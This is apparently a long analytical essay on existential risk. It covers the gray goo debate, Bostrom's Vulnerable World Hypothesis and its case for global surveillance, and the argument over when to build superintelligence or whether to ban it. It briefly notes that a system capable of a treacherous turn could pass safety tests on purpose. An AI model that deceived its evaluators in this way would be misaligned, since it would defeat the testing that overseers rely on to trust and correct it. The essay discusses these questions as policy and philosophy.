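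A bigger problem is that the defences Freitas proposed are also advanced nanotechnology. For instance, he imagined a fleet of tiny flying robots that would use nets to clear replicators from the air. His argument that people could stop an outbreak therefore assumes that the defenders already have machines about as sophisticated as the attacker's, which Bostrom doubted.

Freitas makes a better case that an accident is unlikely. A machine that could digest every kind of living matter in the open would be very complicated, and he thought developing one would take a long, deliberate effort, so nobody would do it by mistake while trying to make something else.

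### The originator changes his mind

Gray goo became a public controversy in Britain in 2003, when newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about nanotechnology. The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering soon began a study. The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) reports that many people at one of its workshops thought self-copying robots were probably physically impossible. Their opinion shows how far Drexler's ideas were from those of scientists in the field, though it doesn't prove that such robots are impossible.

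The Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004) called for research on a more ordinary danger, the effects of very small particles on health and the environment, and recommended rules to limit people's exposure to them. These particles are already in use and may be toxic, but they do not copy themselves, and the risk they pose to factory workers or wildlife is not existential.

The same summer, Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued in the journal *Nanotechnology* that molecular manufacturing did not need free-living replicators. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), a press release about the paper, says that runaway machines remain possible in theory but that manufacturers would have no need for them. Drexler had already described to Smalley an alternative, a factory small enough to fit on a desk that would join molecules into small parts and small parts into larger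 ones. It could make the parts for another factory, so production could still grow very quickly, but the machinery would stay in place and people would have to supply it.

In Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler called the scenario "an obsolete distraction". He also complained that the press had reported him as saying both that nanotechnology was safe and that it might produce terrible weapons. His position was consistent, since he no longer feared runaway machines much but still feared what people might choose to make with a molecular factory, including powerful weapons that did not copy themselves.

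*Unbounding the Future* (1991), by Drexler and his co-authors, had already taken this view, calling the problem of accidents manageable and the potential for abuse "far greater". The arguments of 2004 dealt mainly with accidents, which Bostrom had ranked sixth among the dangers. They did much less to address deliberate misuse, which he had ranked first, because safer ways of manufacturing would not deter someone who wants to destroy the world.

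### A technology that did not arrive

Nanotechnology weapons stayed near the top of the field's concerns for several more years, and at the Oxford conference in 2008 they tied with AI as the most likely cause of extinction. After that, interest faded. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) treats nanotechnology mainly as something a machine might use against people. Ord discussed it only briefly in *The Precipice* (2020) and gave it no separate estimate in his table of risks. It was not a main subject of the forecasting tournament in 2022. In the FUTURES Podcast episode *Ensuring Humanity's Survival w/ Lord Martin Rees*, recorded after *On the Future* was published, the host introduced Rees by listing cyber attacks, biotechnology, AI and climate change.

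The word "nanotechnology" had also changed meaning. By the time Open Philanthropy (2015) interviewed Drexler, it often referred to the study of new materials and very small electronic devices, which had little to do with assemblers. Drexler now called his own idea "atomically precise manufacturing".

As of 2026, nobody is known to have built an assembler or a molecular factory. Chemists have made simpler molecular machines, such as rings that slide along an axle and motors that turn when light shines on them, and three of them won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this. Biochemists can now design proteins that do not exist in nature, work that earned David Baker a share of the 2024 prize. These are advances along the route Drexler outlined in his letters to Smalley. He expected engineers to start with molecular machines that work in liquid, use them to gain some control over where molecules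 react, and then use that control to build better machines. The field is still at the first stage, where Smalley's point about the limits of water-based chemistry has some merit.

### Did the field correct itself?

On the most favourable reading, researchers took a speculative danger seriously, examined it and moved on when the evidence went against it. This reading fits the history of gray goo quite well. Freitas worked out the physical limits, Drexler withdrew his own most famous warning, and Bostrom had never ranked accidents very high.

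It is a less convincing explanation of why the fear of nanotechnology weapons faded. The main technical arguments were over by the end of 2004, yet the conference participants still ranked these weapons joint first four years later. Something else must have changed their minds, most likely that nanotechnology made little progress while AI and biotechnology made a great deal.

That is a good reason to lower an estimate for this century, but a much weaker reason to change Bostrom's list, which had no deadline. His reasons for fearing nanotechnology all concerned what would happen once somebody had it, and a delay of decades does not make the attack harder or the defence easier.

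A less flattering reading is that the rankings follow whatever technologists currently find exciting. The origins of Bostrom's paper give this some support. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, Bostrom explained that the paper grew out of a talk at a gathering of Drexler's Foresight Institute. He pointed out its treatment of nanotechnology and wondered whether the institute could adopt it as a white paper. In his own paper, Freitas thanks Merkle, Phoenix and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, for their comments. The early warnings about nanotechnology came largely from people who expected it to transform the world, and some of them then turned to AI.

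Enthusiasts are often the first to notice a technology's dangers because they have thought about what it might do. But they also tend to expect those dangers too soon. A discussion that attracts mostly believers has the same bias as a survey taken at a conference on catastrophe.

A third possibility is that the fear moved to AI. In 2002 Bostrom listed among the open questions whether superintelligence would come before advanced nanotechnology. Someone who expects superintelligence to come first may count a nanotechnology disaster as an AI disaster, because the AI would invent the weapon. The drop in concern would then partly reflect a change in how people classify the risk.

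The best way to tell these explanations apart would be to divide the estimate in two:

P(extinction from nanotechnology by 2100) = P(the technology exists by 2100) × P(extinction from it, if it exists)

The 5% from 2008 could have been a 50% chance of the technology multiplied by a 10% chance that it would then kill everyone. If the 10% stayed the same, forecasters would have to cut the 50% to 1% to reach 0.1%. If they had lowered it step by step as laboratories missed their targets, that would be strong evidence of self-correction. If they had simply stopped asking the question, it would look more like a loss of interest. Separate estimates for worlds with and without superintelligence would show how much of the fear had moved to AI.

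The large surveys of 2008 and 2022 did not collect these numbers, so the question remains open for weapons. Future results could help settle it. If a laboratory built a small diamond structure by positioning molecules one at a time, quickly and with few errors, people who follow the evidence should raise their estimates at once, even if the press and investors took no notice. They should also lower their estimates for AI if its progress stalled for ten years. An important difference is that researchers can already test AI systems for dangerous behaviour, whereas nobody has ever had one of Drexler's assemblers to test.

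## Could a dangerous invention justify mass surveillance and world government?

In 2002, Bostrom asked what governments should do if a leading laboratory had just built the first assembler. He supposed that dangerous self-copying machines would be much easier to make than a defence against them, that their designs were already on the internet, and that other laboratories were close behind. In that case, a hostile government, a hate group or a lone psychopath would eventually release one. He thought the only option would be to stop the technology from spreading until a defence was ready.

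Bostrom hoped most countries would agree to temporary limits and thorough monitoring. He thought the rest should face persuasion, then pressure, and finally force. In his view, a state that went ahead without controls would endanger the world more than one that fired several nuclear missiles in random directions, so the decision alone would count as aggression. He argued that other countries should use no more force than necessary and might owe compensation to the state's people, most of whom would be blameless. He wanted the public to discuss such cases in advance, because it might be too late to act after the first demonstration of the danger.

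Bostrom's argument is persuasive if the facts are as he describes them, but a government would rarely be so sure of them. A year after his paper appeared, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, largely because of weapons that turned out not to exist.

Bostrom saw force as a last resort. In ordinary times he proposed differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that defences arrive first. He doubted that governments could permanently suppress any technology with large commercial potential. A ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer still mostly works if some people break it, but a single breach of a ban on self-copying machines could be fatal. Governments and funders can, however, influence the order in which inventions arrive. In biology, they could support vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and delay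 work that helps weapon makers. Bostrom also wanted faster progress in surveillance, because it would make rules easier to enforce.

### From the urn to a hypothesis

By 2013, Bostrom was comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is an invention that is easy to make, causes extremely widespread harm and allows no effective defence. The atomic bomb might have been one if it had not required rare material that is expensive to produce. He warned that a civilisation that keeps drawing before it learns to coordinate may eventually draw a black ball.

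In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom made this into a thesis. If technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He means the present state of the world, which has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99% of people strongly oppose what they are doing.
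- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate on global problems when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have many different motives. Most care a good deal about their own interests, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

"Devastation" means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Today 15% would be about 1.2 billion people. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. Humanity could recover from such losses, so the hypothesis could be true even if no invention ever threatened extinction. Bostrom chose this threshold because he thought losses this large would justify drastic measures.

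Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### Four ways to be vulnerable

Bostrom illustrates the possible dangers with imaginary changes to history or physics.

| Example | What goes wrong | Who causes the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from common materials | The few people who want mass destruction |
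| Safe first strike | Whoever attacks first can destroy the enemy's weapons and escape retaliation | Governments that fear an attack |
| Worse global warming | Emissions heat the Earth by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C | Huge numbers of people with ordinary motives |
| Surprising strangelets | A physics experiment turns the planet into exotic matter | Well-meaning scientists who have bad luck |

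The safe first strike may have been closer to reality than it sounds. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had nuclear weapons, especially on submarines, that they expected to survive a surprise attack, so neither expected to gain by striking first. But Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet as saying that for a time the Americans knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were.

An American bomb test in 1954, Castle Bravo, shows how scientists could cause a disaster by accident. They expected an explosion of 6 megatons, and at most 8. It reached 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not add to the explosion. Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that the mistake was in this calculation and not in the earlier one about whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

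### Easy nukes

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom asks what would have happened if Szilard had also realised that anyone could set one off with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass.

Szilard would want to keep this secret. But he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and each person he told could pass it on. If he got the American government to close every physics department, the students it had thrown out would wonder what was so dangerous, and some would work it out. Only one of them would need to talk. If 50 people knew the secret and each had a 5% chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one would do so is

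1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

Once people knew the secret, governments might try to confiscate all the glass and batteries. Bostrom expects that many cities would be destroyed anyway, by extortionists, people seeking revenge and people curious to see what would happen. In his optimistic version, civilisation survives without glass or electricity, under police who execute people on the spot for having forbidden materials.

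The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), gives a reason to take the example seriously. The energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 if bought as electricity. Nuclear bombs are hard to build because their material is hard to make, and nobody could have known that before physicists understood fission.

Bostrom considers four remedies, and finds two of them inadequate.

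To be sure of avoiding every black ball, humanity would have to stop almost all invention, and Bostrom counts such permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. He sees more sense in limited restrictions. For example, he thinks scientists should not develop cheaper ways of enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for bombs that are easier to build.

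This kind of selection is impossible if nothing hints at a ball's colour before it is drawn, so Bostrom gives the balls different textures that offer some clue. He also rejects the excuse that someone else will make a discovery anyway. He argues that scientists whose work doesn't bring a discovery forward are wasting their time, and that if it does, even a month's delay could help. But delay can't solve the problem if destruction remains easier than defence, as in the easy nukes story, where no defence is in sight.

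**Changing people's motives.** Bostrom thinks more than one person in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide, may belong to the apocalyptic residual. He estimates that halving their number would reduce the danger by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows whether a new weapon would require one attacker or thousands.

A simple version of his reasoning treats each power of ten as equally likely. Disaster follows if the number of attackers required is no greater than the number willing. On a logarithmic scale, 8,000 is 3.9 powers of ten and 4,000 is 3.6, so halving the number of willing attackers cuts the risk by

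(3.9 − 3.6) / 3.9 ≈ 8%

Persuasion could do more to prevent a first strike, since only a few governments would need to become friendlier. It looks weak against a threat like more severe global warming. Bostrom suspects that half the world's people would take a harmful action if it saved them as little as 1% of their income. If persuasion doubled the saving they required, it would help only where the action saved them between 1 and 2%.

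### The freedom tag

The two remaining remedies are preventive policing and global governance. To show what the policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", named after a prison design that let a guard watch any inmate at any time. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. Software analyses the recordings as they arrive. If it detects something suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the video and can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Bostrom chose these Orwellian names on purpose. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors. The software blurs intimate body parts, and the system also monitors the officers.

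He says that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of annual world output. That comes to $1.1 trillion for eight billion people. The $140 is an illustration, and he does not work out what the equipment and staff would cost. He adds that the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

How reliable the surveillance system would need to be depends on the weapon. Suppose all 8,000 people in the apocalyptic residual tried to build a nuclear bomb. A system that stopped 99% of them would let 80 through, which would be horrific, but civilisation might survive. If a single attacker could release a disease that killed billions, the system would need to stop all 8,000. To have a 90% chance of doing so, it could miss no more than about one attacker in 76,000. The system would also produce false alarms. If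 it wrongly flagged each person in the world once in ten years, officers would have to investigate about 2.2 million innocent people a day.

Policing within countries would not be enough, because one state that refused to monitor its citizens could shelter an attacker. Bostrom compares such a state, even one that refused out of respect for privacy, to a failed state that harbours pirates. He therefore adds global governance strong enough to make every state comply. This would also deal with the safe first strike, since a world authority could order all states to give up their nuclear weapons and could send inspectors to check that they had.

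Bostrom doubts that governments could wait until the danger was obvious. The superpowers knew for decades that nuclear war could destroy them, yet the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms and never agreed to get rid of them. The agreement to protect the ozone layer is more encouraging. But a black ball might leave governments only days or hours to act. A laboratory could publish an innocent-looking result one week, and the next week a blogger could explain how to kill millions with it. Bostrom suggests that states might build the surveillance system in advance and leave most of it switched off.

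Bostrom says the hypothesis gives a reason to strengthen policing and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not say whether it outweighs the reasons against. Surveillance could protect dictators from revolt and make people afraid to say anything unusual, and a world government that fell into the wrong hands might never allow an alternative. He would start with narrower steps than the freedom tag, such as background checks in some laboratories and better tracking of dangerous materials.

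### When the protection is itself an existential risk

Permanent tyranny is an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's own definition. In 2002, he wrote that advanced surveillance might protect a misguided world government from rebellion. The system that protects humanity from a black ball could therefore also make a bad regime permanent.

This creates a conflict with maxipok, because civilisation might survive the devastation that the hypothesis describes, whereas a permanent tyranny would never end. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a black ball will devastate civilisation this century, and that one such disaster in 50 would be permanent. The existential risk is then 1%. A surveillance system that removed this risk but had a 2% chance of leading to permanent tyranny would double the total. Following maxipok would mean rejecting the system, even though it would save at least 600 million lives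 in expectation. If the chance of tyranny were 0.5%, following maxipok would mean accepting it. Nobody knows either probability well enough to say which case is more realistic. But on the first set of numbers, the system looks better to someone who worries mainly about people now alive, as Rees does, than to someone who follows Bostrom's rule.

Bostrom replies that a careful surveillance project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of tyranny by preventing a worse project that frightened governments would rush into after an attack. He expects that once a few cities had been destroyed, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, or 800,000 innocent people if there were 8,000 plotters. The prediction is plausible, but even a careful system could outlast the people who designed it. Bostrom quotes a warning by the writer Julian Sanchez about cameras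 in every home that officials may switch on only with a warrant. Officials might obey the law for years, but the cameras would be "difficult to dismantle" and would remain available to a less scrupulous government.

Technical safeguards might help. Bostrom suggests that the system should run only if several independent bodies agree, and that each official should see only the information they need. Nielsen asks whether engineers could design "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would stop catastrophes and leave people at least as free as they are now. He notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens, yet large technology companies seem to have done relatively little harm to individuals with such information. He thinks surveillance systems could be improved because existing ones have had little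 outside oversight or competition.

So far this is a research goal, not a design. The comparison with Apple is also weak evidence because, as Nielsen says, Apple does not have the power of life and death over him. A government that could stop any citizen at any moment would have much more opportunity for abuse.

### Could defences keep up?

Bostrom's case for surveillance is much weaker if defences usually arrive in time. The "Friendly World Hypothesis", as Nielsen calls it, is roughly the opposite of Bostrom's view. It holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make its destruction nearly inevitable, even with the policing and governance it has now. Nielsen assumed something like this for most of his life but has come to doubt it.

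He points out that how destructive an invention is depends on what else exists. Fire is less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant buildings and a fire brigade, and a disease that would be a black ball today might be manageable in a world that could produce a vaccine within days. This supports differential technological development, but somebody has to pay for the defences, and companies have the same incentive as countries to pay too little. Nielsen suggests that governments could change the incentives by taxing companies for the harm their technologies cause.

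People often argue that if there were an easy way to destroy the world, natural processes would already have destroyed it. This argument works well for particle collisions, which cosmic rays have been causing for billions of years. Nielsen replies that natural processes produce, by chance, only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, but someone who understands the science can search directly for the dangerous ones.

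Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, which normally puts fires out, and sand made of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants might never have seen a fire. Once they knew enough chemistry, one of them could start one with a little oxygen and a strong spark. The burning magnesium would release more oxygen from the air and spread the fire across the planet. He has not done the detailed calculations. If they confirm the scenario, such a civilisation would have no warning from experience, and the chemistry it needed to discover the danger would also make the fire easy to start.

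Neither hypothesis can be tested in the usual way, because nobody can survey all possible future technologies. Finding a single black ball would show that one existed, but not that humanity had been almost certain to find it. Nielsen suspects that people's opinions depend largely on their training, and that physicists and biologists worry more than economists do because they have seen simple rules produce startling results. That is a good reason to keep an open mind, but a weak justification for mass surveillance.

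### Who would act for humanity?

Even a real danger could give powerful states an excuse to pursue their own interests. In *Existential security*, the political scientist Nathan Sears (2020) argued that governments should treat human-made existential threats as security threats to humankind. He thought that treating them as matters of national security could make them worse. In a reply, Hobson and Corry (2023) warned that shifting the focus of security to humankind might not be as harmless as it sounds.

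Hobson and Corry draw on a theory from international relations, which Sears also used, that calling something a threat to survival is a political act and can persuade people to accept exceptional measures they would normally reject. They add that threats are usually specific and close, while risks can be distant and uncertain, so emergency measures against risks could spread widely and have no obvious end. They also ask who would decide what humanity needs, since empires have often used violence in the name of civilisation. They fear that a global security elite would pursue "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity".

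Hobson wrote this at the Cambridge centre that Rees helped to found, so the criticism comes partly from within the field. Its main target is Sears, but Hobson and Corry call Bostrom's paper the most dramatic example of where such thinking can lead. They are a little unfair to him, since they describe him as calling for these measures when he had declined to judge them overall. But they have good reason to worry, because Bostrom says that, as far as his hypothesis is concerned, it would be enough for one superpower to become dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else, which many countries would consider a disaster in itself.

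Hobson and Corry do not say what governments should do if a black ball turns up, and leaving things as they are also favours some states over others. Governments can ignore emergencies as well as abuse them. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, argues that the threat of nuclear war is already an emergency, and that the liberal international order has maintained the nuclear system instead of dealing with the threat.

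### Rees's more modest programme

Rees agrees with Bostrom that technology gives individuals more power to do harm, and he accepts that freedom, privacy and security will increasingly conflict. He expects that people will have to give up some privacy, but he does not propose watching everyone or creating a world government. In *On the Future* he relies more on scientists' sense of responsibility and on international agencies.

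He compares scientists to the parents of grown-up children, who cannot control what their children do but should still care about it. His models are the physicists who built the atomic bomb and then campaigned for arms control. He also thinks countries may need to give up some sovereignty to new bodies similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency and the World Health Organization. Each of these agencies deals with one subject and depends heavily on its members' cooperation, so it is much less dangerous than a world government but also much less powerful.

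The record of scientific self-restraint is mixed. Szilard persuaded some physicists not to publish their work on fission before the war, but others refused. A dispute over whether to publish experiments on bird flu drew more attention to the results. Bostrom considers most such efforts half-hearted and ineffective, though he admits that a completely successful one might have left no public trace. The scientists who gave up their work on mirror bacteria are a more hopeful example, but it helped that very few laboratories could attempt it.

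As long as dangerous work still needs a specialised laboratory, Rees and Bostrom could support many of the same policies. Bostrom suggests, for instance, licensing amateur biologists and allowing only a few closely monitored companies to make DNA to order. Such rules would be useless against a weapon that anyone could make in a kitchen, and Rees's agencies could not reliably stop it either. Bostrom's system might stop it, but governments would have to build the system before they knew whether such a weapon was possible.

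## Should the building of superintelligence be stopped?

For now, superintelligence would be easier to ban than a weapon that anyone can make at home, because developers train the most advanced AI systems in huge data centres that inspectors could find. In October 2025 Tegmark's Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence. A few months later Bostrom (2026) argued in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people now alive would probably live longer if it arrived fairly soon.

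### From principles to a prohibition

The institute at first sought safeguards on AI development rather than a halt. At its Asilomar conference in January 2017, which Bostrom attended, participants adopted 23 voluntary principles for AI, each supported by at least 90% of them. One is that developers should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety. Another is that systems able to improve themselves should be under strict controls. Under the last, people may build superintelligence, but only for the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organisation.

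By March 2023 the institute wanted a short halt. A week or two after OpenAI released GPT-4, the institute published an open letter in which it asked all laboratories to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. They were to use the time to agree on safety rules that independent experts would audit. If they did not stop quickly, the institute wanted governments to make them. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk, who had registered a new AI company that month.

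The letter failed to slow AI down, and no leading laboratory announced a pause. Tegmark later said that many company heads had privately wanted one but felt trapped in a race in which nobody could stop alone. The letter did make the subject respectable, and politicians began to discuss it.

The statement of October 2025 is one sentence long, after a short preamble. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" with no fixed end date. The prohibition would last until there was both broad scientific consensus that people can build superintelligence safely and controllably and strong public support. The preamble defines superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, and welcomes AI tools that fall short of this. The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, but also Steve Bannon, a former strategist to President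 Trump, Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama, and Prince Harry. More than 100,000 people eventually signed.

The institute also published a poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64% thought that nobody should build superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or that nobody should ever build it, and 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The sponsor had an interest in the result, and answers about unfamiliar technologies depend heavily on the wording. But the gap is so wide that different wording would probably not reverse it.

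Tegmark thinks tools that remain under human control can give people most of what they want from AI, including new medicines. In 2025 he urged companies to calculate the chance that they would lose control of a superintelligence, much as physicists had calculated the danger before the first atomic test. He estimated that chance at above 90% if companies race to build it.

### Surgery or Russian roulette?

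Opponents of superintelligence often compare building it to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky heart surgery. A patient with severe heart disease may die on the operating table, but will certainly die of the disease without an operation. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that everyone will also die if nobody builds it, and points out that about 170,000 people die every day.

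In the paper, Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which leaves out future generations. He also leaves out questions he calls "arcane", such as whether we live in a simulation or whether digital minds have rights.

In his simplest model, the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he assumes the average person has 40 years left to live, which is roughly life expectancy at birth (about 73) minus the median age of the world's population (a little over 30). With it, he assumes medicine could hold everyone's annual risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. People would then live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400.

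If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40. That means

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The 40-year figure is slightly low, because people who have already reached 30 can expect to live past 73, but even 50 years would lower the limit only to 96%. The limit depends much more on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If the treatments worked perfectly but only one person in a hundred received them, average remaining life expectancy would rise from 40 years to about 54, and the limit would be 25%.

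Tegmark's estimate of 90% is below Bostrom's limit of 97%, so even if the two men agreed about the danger, they could disagree about what to do. Their figures also refer to slightly different things. Bostrom notes that people might survive under a superintelligence with the wrong goals, so on his assumptions an even higher chance of building one could be tolerable, perhaps even 100%.

### How long would it be worth waiting?

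A real patient can also postpone the operation until surgeons improve. Bostrom therefore adds safety research to his model, where it cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage every year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but about 2.5% of people die in each year of delay and miss the long life they might have had.

His formula for the best date can be rearranged to give the level of risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the speed at which the risk shrinks, which is about 0.105 if it falls by 10% a year. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

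(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If the risk is already lower than this, the best time is now. The table shows the result for several starting risks.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | Risk at which waiting should end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None | None | 97% |
| 1% | None | None | 14 years | 31 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 15 years | 19% |
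| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2 years | 1% |

Very fast and very slow progress on safety both favour an early launch, because fast progress soon finishes the work and slow progress means that waiting achieves little. Bostrom stresses that most of the delays are modest. But if safety improves by 10% a year, his analysis implies that people should stop waiting while there is still a 19% chance of killing everybody, which amounts to about 1.5 billion expected deaths.

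A reader of the paper worried that each new generation could repeat the calculation and postpone the launch for ever. That would not happen in this model, because the risk keeps falling towards the same fixed level, and repeating the calculation would give the same date.

Bostrom then considers what happens if people care less about a year of life the further away it is. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the 1,400 years gained are worth only about 33, and the ordinary 40 years about 18. The limit for launching immediately, if the only alternative is never launching, then falls from 97% to 44%. The 97% figure therefore depends on valuing a year of life centuries from now as much as next year.

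The limit rises again, to 72%, if life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now. Further improvement makes less and less difference, because once the future is good enough, the main concern is living to see it. Bostrom also allows for diminishing returns, which make people more cautious. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, so extra years apparently count for less when one already has many.

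Here are the effects for a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts the same | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Future years discounted at 3% | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Life afterwards is twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Diminishing returns from extra years | 8.4 years | 21% |

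In this case, none of the changes moves the launch date by more than a few years, but they matter much more when safety improves slowly. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, discounting alone delays an immediate launch by 29 years.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Nobody can launch superintelligence today, and safety research may not advance at a steady rate. In a more detailed model, Bostrom separates the time before anyone has artificial general intelligence (AGI) from any pause between having it and fully deploying it. He expects safety research to speed up at the start of the pause, when researchers can examine the real system and use it to help with their work. He allows for a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fairly fast progress, and then several years at the pre-pause pace before progress becomes very slow.

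On these assumptions, a year of caution achieves the most just after AGI exists, so in many scenarios it would be better to reach AGI sooner than planned and start that productive period earlier. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The best pause usually lasts months or a few years.

He also models safety tests. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its current chance of causing a catastrophe, so tests catch terrible systems more reliably than moderately dangerous ones. If the risk stayed the same between tests, a system with a 10% risk would pass three in a row 73% of the time, and one with a 20% risk 51% of the time. When tests are available, developers should launch soon after good results and wait after bad ones, rather than fix a launch date in advance.

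The advice depends heavily on the assumption that there will be a burst of progress. This is plausible, since engineers usually learn more from a working machine than from a sketch. But a system capable of a treacherous turn might pass the tests on purpose, which would make the results of safety research least trustworthy during the best period for doing it. Companies would also have to stop when the commercial and military rewards for continuing were greatest. Bostrom acknowledges that tests are valuable only if decision-makers let the results change what they do.

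He prefers a pause in which the leading developer gives up some of its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he says that no developer clearly leads now, and that any lead is a few months at most. A pause that long would cover the first burst of progress in his model and little more. For a longer pause, he suggests that the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time and let inspectors check that their main data centres were idle.

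Bostrom is much warier of the kind of prohibition that Tegmark's institute wants. A ban might drive the work into secret programmes or the armed forces, or leave it to the least cooperative states. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, AI might advance suddenly when the ban ended, before society had any practice with weaker systems. Enforcement might require a control apparatus that outlived its purpose. The ban might also never end, which Bostrom compares to a swimmer who means to go in but finds the water too cold every time. The people in charge might always be young and healthy enough to wait, and might always prefer to wait a little longer.

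Some of these objections apply only to badly designed bans. One critic replied that a proper ban would also cover research on chips and algorithms, so no leap would follow. The worry about permanence is harder to answer, because the institute's statement gives no end date for the ban, and scientists might never reach a consensus on the safety of a machine that nobody is allowed to build. A permanent ban would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, though a 50-year ban would not.

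### Whose lives count most?

The best launch date also differs from person to person. Someone aged 85 can't wait ten years for a safer launch, whereas a healthy 20-year-old almost certainly can. People who are ill, poor or miserable also have less to lose. Bostrom therefore argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch than in his other models. He considers whether the young populations of poor countries might reverse this, but finds that people in rich countries still have more years left on average.

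One could object, on what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that old people have already had their share of life, and that it is bad to die before about 70 but not much better to live far beyond it. This would favour a long delay, since the young would be risking their normal lifespan for extra centuries of little value. Bostrom thinks the view is mistaken and that it appeals to people because old age today often brings poor health and loneliness. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

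The argument from the worst off also depends on their getting the treatments. Another reader pointed out that access to new medicine depends on wealth and politics, and that the main beneficiaries might be a few thousand billionaires. If 3,000 people gained 1,360 years each and nobody else gained anything, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours, but all eight billion people would have faced the danger. Bostrom treats such questions as outside the paper's scope. Cheap treatments might well reach everyone within a few decades, but the poor would be among the last to get them, despite having shared the risk from the start.

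### Critics and replies

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, writes that Bostrom has influenced his thinking on AI as much as almost anyone, but that Bostrom's paper infuriated him. Bostrom states that the paper doesn't by itself support any particular policy and that he has left the impersonal perspective for future work. Häggström sees these caveats as a way to deny responsibility. He expects readers to conclude that haste is good, and anyone who objects to be told that the paper was only an exercise. He thinks Bostrom should be held responsible for choosing which half of the problem to publish first.

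In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied to similar complaints. He said that the person-affecting view isn't his considered position and that he would not argue it is correct. But he thinks it might form part of a more complicated view, and that philosophers can make progress by studying one part at a time. His earlier papers had treated the impersonal view in the same way. This is a fair defence of the method but a weaker one of the wording, because several of the paper's boldest sentences, including the one that calls surgery the "appropriate analogy", come without the qualification.

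Häggström also argues that the model measures wellbeing and leaves out most of what people want. Many parents would not gamble their children's lives for a chance to live to 1,000, and many people care about future generations. Bostrom discusses concern for relatives in his paper, but suggests that it roughly cancels out because people love their parents as well as their children. His reply covers only people already alive, not future generations.

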